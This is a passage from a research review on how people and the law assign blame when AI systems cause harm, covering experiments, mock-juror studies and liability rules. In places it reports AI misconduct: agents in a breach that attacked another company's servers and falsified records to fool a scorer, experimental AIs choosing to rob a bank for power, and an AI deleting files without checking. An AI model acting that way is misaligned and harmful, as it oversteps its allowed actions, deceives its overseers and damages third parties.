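Another 97 of the 815 participants read articles about the dangers of AI: an overview of catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google and warning about AI, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail experiment. Hou and colleagues added this group to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind.

After the reading, participants in one of the five groups had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of more than 147,000 in favour of a change. They also had less faith in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. The questions about testing were different after the reading, but harder questions are unlikely to explain this drop, because the other four groups answered the same questions and became slightly more confident.

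Judgments of responsibility changed much less. The results narrowly favoured no change in how people ranked developers, by a factor of 3.27, and were inconclusive for the AI. Reading about a model that used blackmail did not noticeably lead people to excuse developers in the ordinary cases that followed. The answers might have been different if the questions had been about the blackmail itself.

The result on loss of control was also inconclusive, but the design could have hidden an effect. Before reading, participants rated their agreement with fairly mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they rated more extreme ones, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Average agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were more extreme. It fell by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale among those who had read about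 danger, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points in the other groups. The danger articles may have made people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been, but Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the danger group.

Participants also wrote a short description of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. Those who had read about danger used more human-like language the second time. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor of 2.671 is below their own threshold for even moderate evidence. Among participants who read about language models, those given the human-like version did not use more human-like language in their descriptions than those given the plain one (Bayes factor of about 18 in favour of no difference). This is some evidence against the idea that readers simply copy the wording they read.

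### How far the null result reaches

In the wording comparison, participants read neutral explainers of how the technology works and then judged unrelated cases, none of which involved an AI acting on an aim of its own. They never read about an AI system doing harm and then said who was to blame for that harm. Readers can easily ignore the word "think" in an article about neural networks when deciding who should have checked a restaurant's allergy advice, but "went rogue" is harder to ignore when judging who was responsible for the event it describes.

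The experiment also took place in a single session, which averaged 38 minutes. People encounter human-like descriptions of AI over years, and many participants had surely seen plenty already, so a few more pages may have added little. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure could have a larger effect, and that even a small effect could matter across a whole population. Freire and colleagues call for controlled studies that follow people over time. Until someone runs them, there is no good evidence of a slow effect, but researchers can't rule one out.

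Researchers could test the effect of headlines directly and fairly cheaply. They could give participants the same report of the breach under either "OpenAI's models go rogue and hack startup" or "OpenAI loses control of models that hacked startup", then ask how much they blame the company and how much they blame the models. Separate ratings would work better than the ranking Hou and colleagues used, because in a ranking the AI can move up only if a human party moves down. Someone who blamed both the models and OpenAI more after reading about the breach could not show that in a ranking.

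## When experiments lead people to blame the machine

Rewording an article about AI did little to change whom readers held responsible for harm. Changing what the AI does in a story has a much larger effect. Readers mostly blame the AI when it chose to commit a crime, and mostly blame the human when a human ordered the AI to commit the same crime. It is harder to tell whether people who blame the machine more also blame its maker less, partly because several experiments used questions in which one party's share of the blame could rise only if another's fell.

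### Who decided to rob the bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American adults. In every story, hacking at a fictional bank costs the bank and its customers millions of dollars. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They rated each party separately, so they could blame everyone fully or nobody at all.

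In the first experiment, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI assistant to "generate money quickly". The AI weighs its options and decides on its own to hack the bank. Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and Brown 45. They also rated the AI as better able than Brown to foresee the harm (68 to 38). In their written explanations, they most often mentioned intent and foreseeability (26% of responses), followed by the AI's autonomy (20%) and the fact that a norm was broken (18%).

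The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one version, Brown orders the AI to break into accounts at the bank. In another, he makes the same vague request as before. In the third, he asks for nothing but mentions that he hopes to fund a political campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence, so it robs the bank.

| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for Brown |
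|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack | 47 | 87 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 73 | 49 |

Participants mostly blamed Brown when he ordered the crime, even though the AI carried it out, and mostly blamed the AI when it chose the crime itself. Letting the AI choose the goal as well did not measurably increase the blame it received. This is surprising, because AI safety researchers would find a system that seeks power far more alarming than one that commits a crime to achieve someone else's goal. But participants were judging a robbery that had already happened, and they could have feared the power-seeking AI more without blaming it more.

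Brown's rating of 49 in the last version is also odd, since he had asked for nothing. Participants may have wanted a human to blame, or may have distrusted a man whose campaign stood to gain.

Blame therefore seems to depend heavily on who chose the harmful means. Each participant read only one version, so the experiment could not show whether individuals would switch explanations. But the groups came from the same pool of people, so the simplest interpretation is that the same person would blame a human for misuse and a machine for misalignment. If so, many people can't tell a pollster whether they generally blame AI or humans, because their answer depends on the case.

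The July 2026 breach resembles the story with the vague request, because OpenAI gave its agents a task and they chose to attack Hugging Face. However, Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI "took the initiative" and made its decision autonomously, while people who heard about the real breach had to infer that or take it from a headline. The experiment shows how people distribute blame once they have accepted the agent explanation, but not how readily they accept it.

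### The same conduct by a human and by an AI

The third experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Comparing these results with the earlier ones shows how people judged a human and an AI for the same conduct.

| Conduct | Blame if a human did it | Blame if an AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
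| Asked vaguely for money | 50 | 26 |
| Chose to hack after a vague request | 94 | 74 |

The human received more blame in every row. Participants gave the AI a blame rating of 74 for choosing to hack, but others gave a human 94 for the same choice, so participants were not holding the AI to a harsher standard. The gap was widest when the human or AI was following an order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse, and see less freedom in a machine that does what its user tells it.

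Some of the swapped stories are hard to believe. The AI wants the money to launch "its own political campaign", and one version calls it "rogue" before participants rate it. Participants who found this absurd might have blamed the human by default.

### Adding a developer and taking the AI apart

The fourth experiment introduced the company that built the AI. In the version with the vague request, the developer had not done enough security testing, and Brown left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and Brown's at 36. This story is the closest to the breach, though in the breach OpenAI both developed the AI and set the task. The result suggests that people who know a company was careless will blame the company most but still blame the machine a good deal, which combines the maker and agent explanations.

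Without a developer in the story, Brown had received a blame rating of 50 and the AI 74. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer lowered the user's rating but left the AI's largely unaffected. The fall in Brown's rating is surprising because he behaved worse in the new version, where he walked away from the AI. But the evidence that the developer affected the two ratings differently is weak. Brown's fell by 13 points and the AI's by 5, and a direct test found no significant difference between those falls. The two versions were also tested in separate experiments with different participants, and the later group was about eight years older on average.

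In the version where Brown orders the crime, the developer knew from its own tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave this developer 78, about the same as the developer that had failed to test properly. People may still judge a company more harshly for knowing of a danger than for never looking for one. The comparison could have hidden that difference because this version also had a criminal user, to whom participants gave 88.

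In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. After the vague request, participants gave the tool 79 and the model 70. Brown received only 28, although he had received 50 for the same actions in the second experiment. Carro and Lagnado suspect that people divide responsibility among all the parties they see, even when nobody tells them that the total is fixed. If so, a company could reduce its share of the blame by describing its system as many parts. But the effect did not appear when Brown ordered the crime, and this comparison also relied on separately recruited groups.

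### Whether blaming the machine spares people

Critics of the word "rogue" fear that the public will blame a company less if it sees the company's AI as a culprit. Testing this requires keeping the company's conduct the same and changing only how people see the machine. The fall in Brown's blame from 87 to 50 in the second experiment isn't evidence for this fear, because Brown's conduct also changed, and asking for money is less wrong than ordering a robbery.

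*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) came closer to such a test. In the first of three studies, 180 people read cases based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled a man's African American friends as gorillas. They divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmer and 35% to the company. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

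In another study, Joo changed how much of a mind people saw in an AI. The 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some of them also read that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and was "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar. This raised the AI's share of the blame from 6% to 10% and lowered the company's from 29% to 23%. Both changes were only just significant on Joo's one-sided tests, which look for a change in one direction, and neither would have been significant on ordinary two-sided tests. Joo had also not predicted whose share would fall, and the company was one of several parties whose share could have fallen by chance.

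More importantly, the shares had to total 100%, so any blame given to Tony had to be taken from someone else. In the remaining study, Joo let 163 people rate each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. Giving the AI a name, a dog and a favourite film again raised its rating, from 2.4 to 3.0. The company's rating also rose, from 5.6 to 6.0, though this could be chance. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of effects most compatible with the data, ran from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83. This almost rules out the idea that making the AI human-like reduced the company's blame. Even the link between seeing a mind in an AI and blaming it may not hold everywhere, since it was weak among mock jurors.

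Schoenherr and Thomson (2024), in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, also found that people don't treat responsibility as a fixed sum. They asked university students to assign responsibility for failures of automation, and the ratings added up to more than 100%. This makes sense for blame, because two people who plan a burglary together can each be wholly to blame for it. Compensation does have to be divided, because the victim lost a definite amount and someone has to decide who pays how much of it.

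Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, examined whether people who blame an AI more blame the humans involved less. In three studies with 1,153 people, participants considered an AI that turned down a job applicant or wrongly judged that a hospital patient's case was not critical, and rated the blame due to the AI, its developer and its user separately. Those who justified their answers by pointing to the machine's role blamed it more, by about 1.8 points on a seven-point scale, and also blamed the developer slightly more. Those who rejected the idea of blaming a machine tended, if anything, to blame the developer slightly less. These correlations are the opposite of what we would expect if people used the machine as a scapegoat, but they can't show what would happen if someone were persuaded that the machine was to blame.

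Lima and colleagues also found that people judge the parties by different standards. When the AI explained that it had rejected an applicant because she was a woman, participants blamed the developer and user more, but their blame for the AI did not increase. When a patient died, blame rose most for the hospital that used the AI.

Some evidence points to a trade-off even with free ratings. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) described a driver with an AI assistant that gave advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, they rated the assistant 47 points higher when it had been on than when it had been off, and the driver 28 points lower. They still held the driver much more responsible than the assistant and readily agreed that the assistant was only a tool.

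Longin and colleagues then removed the AI label and described an ordinary warning device. Participants held this device no more responsible when it was on than when it was off, which suggests that the label mattered. The result for the driver is less clear. His responsibility rating was still 17 points lower with the device on, although the main analysis did not find this difference significant. Part of the reduction in the driver's responsibility may therefore have come from having any warning system at all.

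People's expectations of a machine may also affect how much they blame it. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith, in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, found that people who believed in perfect automation blamed an AI system more and the human analyst working with it less. In both this study and that of Longin and colleagues, the human who received less blame was the person using the AI. Neither finding shows that the public would excuse the company that built it, which is what the critics fear, and Joo's study with free ratings is evidence against that.

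### When a human and an AI work as a team

Employees may face the opposite danger. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 1,801 people judged a bank loan team made up of a human and either a human colleague or an AI. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not reveal which member was at fault.

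Participants held a person more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, by roughly 7 to 14 points out of 100. In the last experiment, those who read about an employee called Jo rated Jo's responsibility at 64 with an AI teammate and 55 with a human one. Those who imagined themselves in Jo's place took less responsibility overall, but the gap was similar (56 with an AI and 45 with a human). They didn't use the AI as an excuse, though people are usually quick to excuse themselves.

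This seems to contradict the bank robbery stories, in which people mostly blamed an AI that acted on its own. The results probably differ because of what participants were told. Carro and Lagnado said who had chosen the crime. Nyilasy and colleagues did not specify this, and participants appear to have assumed that the human had more freedom to act. In the experiment that measured this perceived autonomy, it accounted for a little under half of the effect. How much mind people saw in the teammate did not explain the effect.

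The pattern resembles the moral crumple zone that Elish described, but it may also be partly due to the response scale. In three of the four experiments, participants moved a slider between the two teammates, so they could not fully blame both, and they could not blame the bank for putting an AI on the team or the firm that supplied it. The results show that people blame the employee more than the AI when those are the only two choices.

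### Conflicting results on cars and robots

Two studies of driving, both involving the computational social scientist Edmond Awad, produced opposite answers about whether people blame the machine more than the human. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) examined cars in which a human and a machine share control. When both made an error and a pedestrian died, people consistently blamed the machine less than the human. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared automated vehicles with human drivers who made mistakes. People blamed the automated vehicles more, whether the situation was easy or hard.

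This could be because people can blame the human at the controls of a shared car, whereas when nobody else is driving, their blame for "the vehicle" may include the company that made it. But this can't explain every conflict. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes two other studies that compared automated and human-caused crashes of equal severity. One found that people held the automated vehicle less responsible than a human driver, and the other found that they judged the automated crash more harshly.

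A farming experiment shows how much can depend on which of a study's results a later writer cites. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot with AI, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions, a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill. In others, heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody fell ill.

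Carro and Lagnado cite this experiment as showing that people blame a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision. That is accurate for the versions in which people fell ill. But Stuart and Kneer conclude that participants "did not generally attribute more or less blame" to AI, because whether Jarvis was a robot, a human or a company had only a small overall effect, far smaller than the effect of what Jarvis knew. Participants also blamed the company about as much as the human, so they were not generally reluctant to blame something that isn't a person.

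Oddly, when the robot knew about the pollution, participants blamed it less if people fell ill than if nobody did. The statistical evidence for this is weak, but Stuart and Kneer plausibly suggest that real victims make people look for a human who is really responsible. The robot worked for a farming company, Shill & Co., which was an obvious candidate, but the study's questions were only about the robot. Participants who blamed the company could express this only by giving the robot a lower score.

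Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people credit machines with knowledge only as a figure of speech. On one screen, they asked participants how far they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it in quotation marks, or merely had information about it. Participants did not favour the more cautious wordings for the robot any more than they did for the human. Many people apparently mean it literally when they say that a machine knows what it is doing, at least when they have already read in the story that it does.

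### Invented crimes and ready-made suspects

Nearly all these participants were online panel volunteers who spent a few minutes on an invented case, and real cases are more complicated. In the bank robbery stories, an investigation has confirmed what the AI did and why, but METR's investigators could not be sure of the agents' motives after six days at OpenAI. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that more context could change the results, for example if the person giving a criminal instruction were testing the AI's security, as OpenAI was.

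The questions also list the AI among those who could be blamed. A person who would never have thought of blaming software may assign it a little blame because the researcher seems to consider this reasonable. Joo asked people to divide up responsibility but allowed no share below 1%, so participants apparently could not assign the AI zero. This minimum may account for some of the 8% that the AI received.

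Lima and colleagues collected written answers that give an idea of how many people would object to blaming a machine if they could. Of the 993 participants whose explanations the researchers could classify, about 18% rejected blaming a machine, and 42% pointed to the machine's role or explicitly blamed it. Nearly half mentioned that humans had programmed it. The participants had just rated the machine, so they probably mentioned it more often than they would have unprompted.

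Survey participants also face no consequences for blaming an AI or for accepting blame themselves. The participants who took more responsibility when they worked with an AI were accepting blame for a mistake at an imaginary bank. A real loan officer who might lose her job over such a mistake would have a much stronger reason to blame the software.

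## What mock jurors do with the blame they place on an AI

In an American negligence case, where one party claims that another's carelessness caused harm, jurors often divide the fault into percentages, which a judge converts into money. Jurors can't assign fault to an AI system because it isn't a legal person, so those who privately blame it must give its share to someone else. A real verdict doesn't reveal whom they chose. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, researchers asked 199 Americans to divide fault twice, first with the AI as an option and then without it. In most of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to its user or the victim rather than to the company that had deployed it.

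### Four accidents, judged three times

Each participant judged two of four invented cases. In each case, a victim who had lost $100,000 sued the AI's user and its deployer, neither of whom had meant any harm. In one, a fan used AI and other software to fake recordings of an influencer crying for help, and a scammer played one of them to her husband to collect a ransom. In another, a man with a kidney condition ended up in hospital after following an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. In the third, an editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers, and the author lost his book deal. In the last, a restaurant owner asked an AI to fix his slow website, and the AI deleted the files of a neighbour who shared his server, much as a coding agent deleted PocketOS's data.

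The researchers first taught participants what counts as legal fault. An act had to be careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and people could have foreseen that kind of harm. Participants who passed a test on this went through three phases:

1. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI.
2. They learned that an AI cannot bear legal fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
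3. They learned rules that turn fault into money, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed what each party might have to pay.

Of the 190 participants who passed a reading check on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one. Participants blamed it most often for the leaked novel (40% of verdicts) and the deleted files (37%), where the deployer's product had contributed to the loss. They blamed it less often for the fake kidnapping (16%) and the diet (10%), which the researchers wrote so that the deployer had not contributed.

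How much participants blamed the AI had almost no link to how human-like they thought AI was. At the end, they rated how far the AI systems they use in daily life can plan and control themselves, and how far those systems can feel pain and pleasure. The fault they had given the AI correlated at 0.12 with the ratings for planning and self-control and at 0.11 with those for pain and pleasure. Both 95% confidence intervals included zero and neither went above 0.26, so a strong link is unlikely. But two-thirds of participants gave AI a zero for both pain and pleasure, and with so little variation in those ratings, a correlation would be hard to detect. The questions were also about products like ChatGPT, and participants may have thought differently about the AI in the case. One participant who gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted files explained that it had acted "without checking with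 anyone first", a complaint about its conduct that doesn't require it to feel anything.

The study also tested the Path Model. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether the victim, the deployer and the user had each caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have. When these answers made one party more blameworthy than another, participants gave that party at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% when the shares were shuffled at random. When two parties had identical answers, their shares were within 10 points only 37% of the time, compared with 27% when shuffled. The model therefore predicts which party will get more fault much better than how much each will get.

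### Measuring leaked blame

The researchers say that blame "leaks" when the AI's share goes to someone other than its deployer. They measured this leakage against two baselines because its size depends on where the AI's share should have gone.

Absolute leakage assumes that the deployer should take over all of the AI's fault, while the victim and the user keep the shares they had. Any overall increase in those two shares is a leak:

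*absolute leakage = (victim's new share − victim's old share) + (user's new share − user's old share)*

Proportional leakage assumes that all three remaining shares should grow by the same factor until they total 100% again. Each party then has an expected share, and a leak is whatever the victim and the user receive beyond theirs:

*expected share = 100 × old share ÷ (100 − AI's old share)*

*proportional leakage = (victim's new share − victim's expected share) + (user's new share − user's expected share)*

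Three participants at first divided the fault for the leaked novel the same way: 10% to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor who used the AI and 15% to the AI. Their verdicts differed once they could no longer blame the AI.

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 points | −8 points |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | 0 points |
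| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | 17 points |

Participant A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The proportional leak is negative because the deployer received more than its expected 47%. Participant B increased everyone's share in proportion. Participant C added 15 points to the victim and 10 to the user, for an absolute leak of 25 points. The expected shares were 11.8% for the victim and 41.2% for the user, so the proportional leak was 17 points (13.2 plus 3.8). Since the AI's original share was only 15 points, Participant C must also have reconsidered the deployer's conduct.

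By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had given the AI some fault (73%). It went only to the user in 31 of them, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. A user who takes on the AI's share is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The proportional measure covers only 95 verdicts, because two participants had given the AI 100% of the fault and left no other shares to scale up. By that measure, blame leaked in 26 verdicts (27%). So roughly 45 verdicts count as leaks only if one thinks the deployer should have absorbed all of the AI's share.

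The researchers had no control group that divided the fault twice without learning anything in between. People often change their numbers when they answer a question again, and Participant C's lower figure for the deployer may be an example. A rough check would be to measure how much participants changed the 292 verdicts that initially gave the AI nothing, since those changes can't have come from the AI's share. Real jurors also never have the AI on their list, so some may never set aside a share for it.

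### Who should take over the AI's share

Choosing a baseline means deciding who should answer for what a machine does. Two participants took opposing views. One moved the AI's fault to its maker because, if a machine can't be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". The other wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility".

The argument for full absorption is that the AI is like an employee. American law generally holds employers liable for their employees' careless acts at work. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court treated the employer as 64% at fault. Without a similar rule for AI, a company could reduce its liability by replacing an employee with an AI agent that makes the same mistakes. Strict product liability, which doesn't require proof that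 the producer was careless, could also put the AI's whole share on the deployer.

Proportional scaling follows what courts commonly do when one wrongdoer can't pay. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California court scaled up the remaining parties' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. But a bankrupt defendant often has no connection to the other parties, whereas the deployer in these cases built the AI and chose to release it. Scaling also makes a partly careless victim pay for some of the fault assigned to the AI.

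The proportional measure also fails when a juror puts no blame on the company. The participant who gave the AI 65% for deleting the files said they wouldn't put separate blame on the company. Scaling up a share of zero gives zero, so the company would pay nothing. Critics of the word "rogue" fear this outcome, yet the measure would record no leak.

But full absorption can be unfair to the deployer. In the kidnapping case, nobody could show that the scammer had played the recording made with AI, and in the diet case, a doctor testified that the AI's plan was safe. About a quarter of the 97 verdicts came from these two cases. A participant who realised that the AI had done nothing wrong would have been right to leave the deployer out, but the absolute measure would still count that as a leak.

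### What a leak costs the victim

When jurors place some of the blame on the victim, the effect on compensation depends on state law. Under comparative negligence, compensation falls by the victim's percentage of fault, so a victim who is 10% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $90,000. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer updated in June 2026, lists Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia as still generally using contributory negligence. It lists another 35 states that reduce compensation but bar victims whose fault reaches 50% or 51%.

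The cost also depends on the liability rule when one defendant has no money. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim doesn't recover the share of the defendant who can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full award from any defendant at fault. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018) lists seven states that apply joint and several liability in full, 29 that limit it (often to defendants above a certain percentage of fault), and 14 that use several liability alone.

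The table applies these rules to the three verdicts on the leaked novel, using comparative negligence without a bar.

| Participant | Both defendants can pay | User can't pay, several liability | User can't pay, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| B | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| C | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

If the editor can pay, Participant C's verdict costs the author $15,000 more than Participant A's. If he can't and each defendant owes only its own share, the difference is $25,000.

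Under contributory negligence, the author would get nothing from any of the three, because he was already 10% at fault before the AI's share moved. Shifting some of the AI's share of the blame to the victim does the most damage there when the victim had no fault. Two extra percentage points of fault would cost that victim $100,000, compared with $2,000 under comparative negligence. The four contributory negligence states also apply joint and several liability in full, so shifting blame to the user would cost a blameless victim there nothing, as long as the deployer is at least slightly at fault and can pay.

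A 50% bar on recovery can hurt victims even when the proportional measure shows no leak. Suppose a juror assigns 45% of the blame to the victim and 15% to the AI. If the deployer absorbs the AI's share, the victim stays at 45% and can recover $55,000. If the AI's share is instead divided among the other parties in proportion to their blame, the victim's share rises to about 53% and the victim recovers nothing.

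### Do jurors adjust the fault to get the victim paid?

In the third phase, about a third of participants learned only comparative negligence and several liability, under which one point of fault never makes a large difference. The others learned a rule with a threshold: contributory negligence, a 50% bar, joint and several liability, or a version of it that applies only to defendants at least 51% at fault. The researchers tested whether participants would change their findings to put the victim on the better side of the threshold.

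Participants rarely crossed a threshold, doing so in 10 of 258 verdicts (3.9%), nine times in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, who had not heard of the thresholds, 3 of 131 verdicts crossed one (2.3%). None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect alone. Together, they raised the share of verdicts on the victim's side by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 0.3 to 7.6).

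Participants who crossed a threshold and explained their verdict didn't mention the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, enough to avoid the bar, and otherwise repeated an earlier explanation. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51% after assuming that the company had given its user reason to think the manuscript would be safe, although this wasn't in the case.

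Evidence from outside AI suggests that real juries may respond more strongly. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, analysed 823 jury findings from 2001 and 2005. Juries put more than half the fault on the victim in 21.9% of cases in states where such victims can still recover damages, but in only 7.5% in states where they get nothing. Some of this gap could arise because victims who are mostly at fault have less reason to sue in the second group of states.

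In *The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries*, Leibman, Bennett and Fetter (1998) showed students a four-hour simulated trial about a collision with a pizza company's truck, then had them deliberate in 84 juries. Some knew that a victim more than 50% at fault would get nothing. They put 44.0% of the fault on the defendants, compared with 34.4% among those who didn't know. They also gave the company a larger share, 29.3% compared with 16.3%, but did not give a larger share to the other defendant, the State of Indiana.

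The AI study may have found a smaller effect because its participants had already divided the fault twice, and the researchers reminded them of their previous answers. Leibman and colleagues' juries learned about the bar on recovery before they decided anything, heard a lawyer point it out, and could persuade one another. Participants in the AI study worked alone and heard no lawyers. In addition, only 14 of the 58 verdicts under contributory negligence began with the victim between 1% and 20% at fault, the range in which the researchers most expected jurors to spare the victim from the rule.

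### An exception for careless deployers

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* proposes that states that normally restrict joint and several liability make a narrow exception for cases where a deployer and a user have both carelessly contributed to unintended harm through generative AI. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for harm from hazardous substances.

If the editor in the novel case had no money, the exception would raise the author's compensation under Participant C's verdict from $30,000 to $75,000. That is still less than the $90,000 he could have recovered under Participant A's verdict, because the exception doesn't affect blame that jurors shift to the victim. It also wouldn't help if jurors blamed the machine so much that they found the deployer faultless.

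The researchers argue that jurors are unlikely to invent fault for an innocent company just to reach its money, since so few crossed a threshold in the experiment. The truck trial gives some reason to doubt this, because the juries who knew about the bar put the extra fault on the company, and under this exception a finding of 1% would be enough. The researchers also accept that the added liability could slow small AI companies, but they think stronger incentives to prevent harm outweigh this.

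Neither the proposal nor the experiment covers intentional harm. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI heavily when it chose to rob a bank, so jurors in a case like the July breach might have more blame to reassign. OpenAI was both deployer and user in that breach, so jurors could shift the agents' share of the blame away from OpenAI only to Hugging Face, if they thought Hugging Face should have protected its systems better.

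## Which explanation laws and liability bills adopt

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have so far refused to make AI systems liable for harm, so a person or company has to pay. They disagree about how much a victim should have to prove to be compensated. Some rules require proof that a product was defective, others require proof that a company behaved badly, and a few proposals would make a company pay for any harm its AI caused. The agent explanation has little influence on liability law, but it appears in several laws on reporting incidents.

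### Robots as legal persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" with a duty to make good any damage they caused. The nearest existing model was the company, which has no body or mind but can own money and pay damages. The proposal was meant for robots that make their own decisions, so it tied legal responsibility to the machine's autonomy, much as the agent explanation does. The resolution did not bind the Commission, which never proposed such a law.

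More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to legal personality for robots in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction and sensational press reports. They also argued that no existing legal status would fit. A robot with the status of a human being could claim human rights, while one with the status of a company would still need people to direct it. In October 2020 the Parliament changed its position and rejected legal personality for AI systems in a new resolution on AI liability.

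In the United States, Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have already passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws also cover things like animals and parts of the natural environment, so their supporters were not worried only about AI. In September 2025 Thaddeus Claggett, an Ohio state representative, introduced a bill that goes further. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, prevent anyone from marrying one, and hold owners, users and developers responsible for harm the systems cause.

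None of this contradicts the agent explanation. A legislature can accept that an AI system pursued an aim and still bar lawsuits against it, just as a dog can pursue an aim but can't be sued.

### The machine as an employee

The law on employers offers a way to use the agent explanation without making an AI a legal person. An employer's duty to pay for employees' careless acts covers only acts within the scope of the job. It would cover a courier who hits a cyclist while delivering parcels, but probably not one who does so after taking the van to the beach for the day. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, an act is outside the job if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

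OpenAI's agents would be a hard case. As KQED put it, the models "were told to hack", but not to break into another company's servers. Employers often have to pay for acts they have forbidden, so disobedience alone would not settle the matter. A court would also have to ask what the agents were trying to achieve. They were trying to pass OpenAI's test, which points towards liability, but they cheated, which defeated its purpose. The court would therefore need evidence of their motives, which even METR could not settle.

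The *Restatement* avoids this problem by classifying computer programs as tools of the people who use them. A court that wanted to treat an AI as an employee would have to extend the law.

### Reporting a deceptive machine

The agent explanation has had more success in laws that require companies to report incidents. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 make developers of the most advanced models report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test meant to bring it out and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

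Whether a company must report such an incident therefore depends partly on what its AI system was trying to do. In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the breach met every part of the definition. The hardest part to meet was the risk of catastrophe, since nobody had been hurt and the financial damage was limited. The evidence METR published in August only weakly supports a finding of deception. The agents falsified records, but mainly to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer could dispute whether deceiving a scorer counts as deceiving the developer.

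Arnold and Llerena also find the definition circular. Officials need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive, but the company has to report only if it was. They would rather have companies report any event that is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in dangerous fields or exposes a security failure. Officials could then learn of an incident before anyone had determined whether the model intended to deceive.

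### Software as a product

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 is the clearest example of the defect explanation in law. The directive, which sets out what the laws of EU member states must achieve, replaces one from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. Victims must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to show that the producer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

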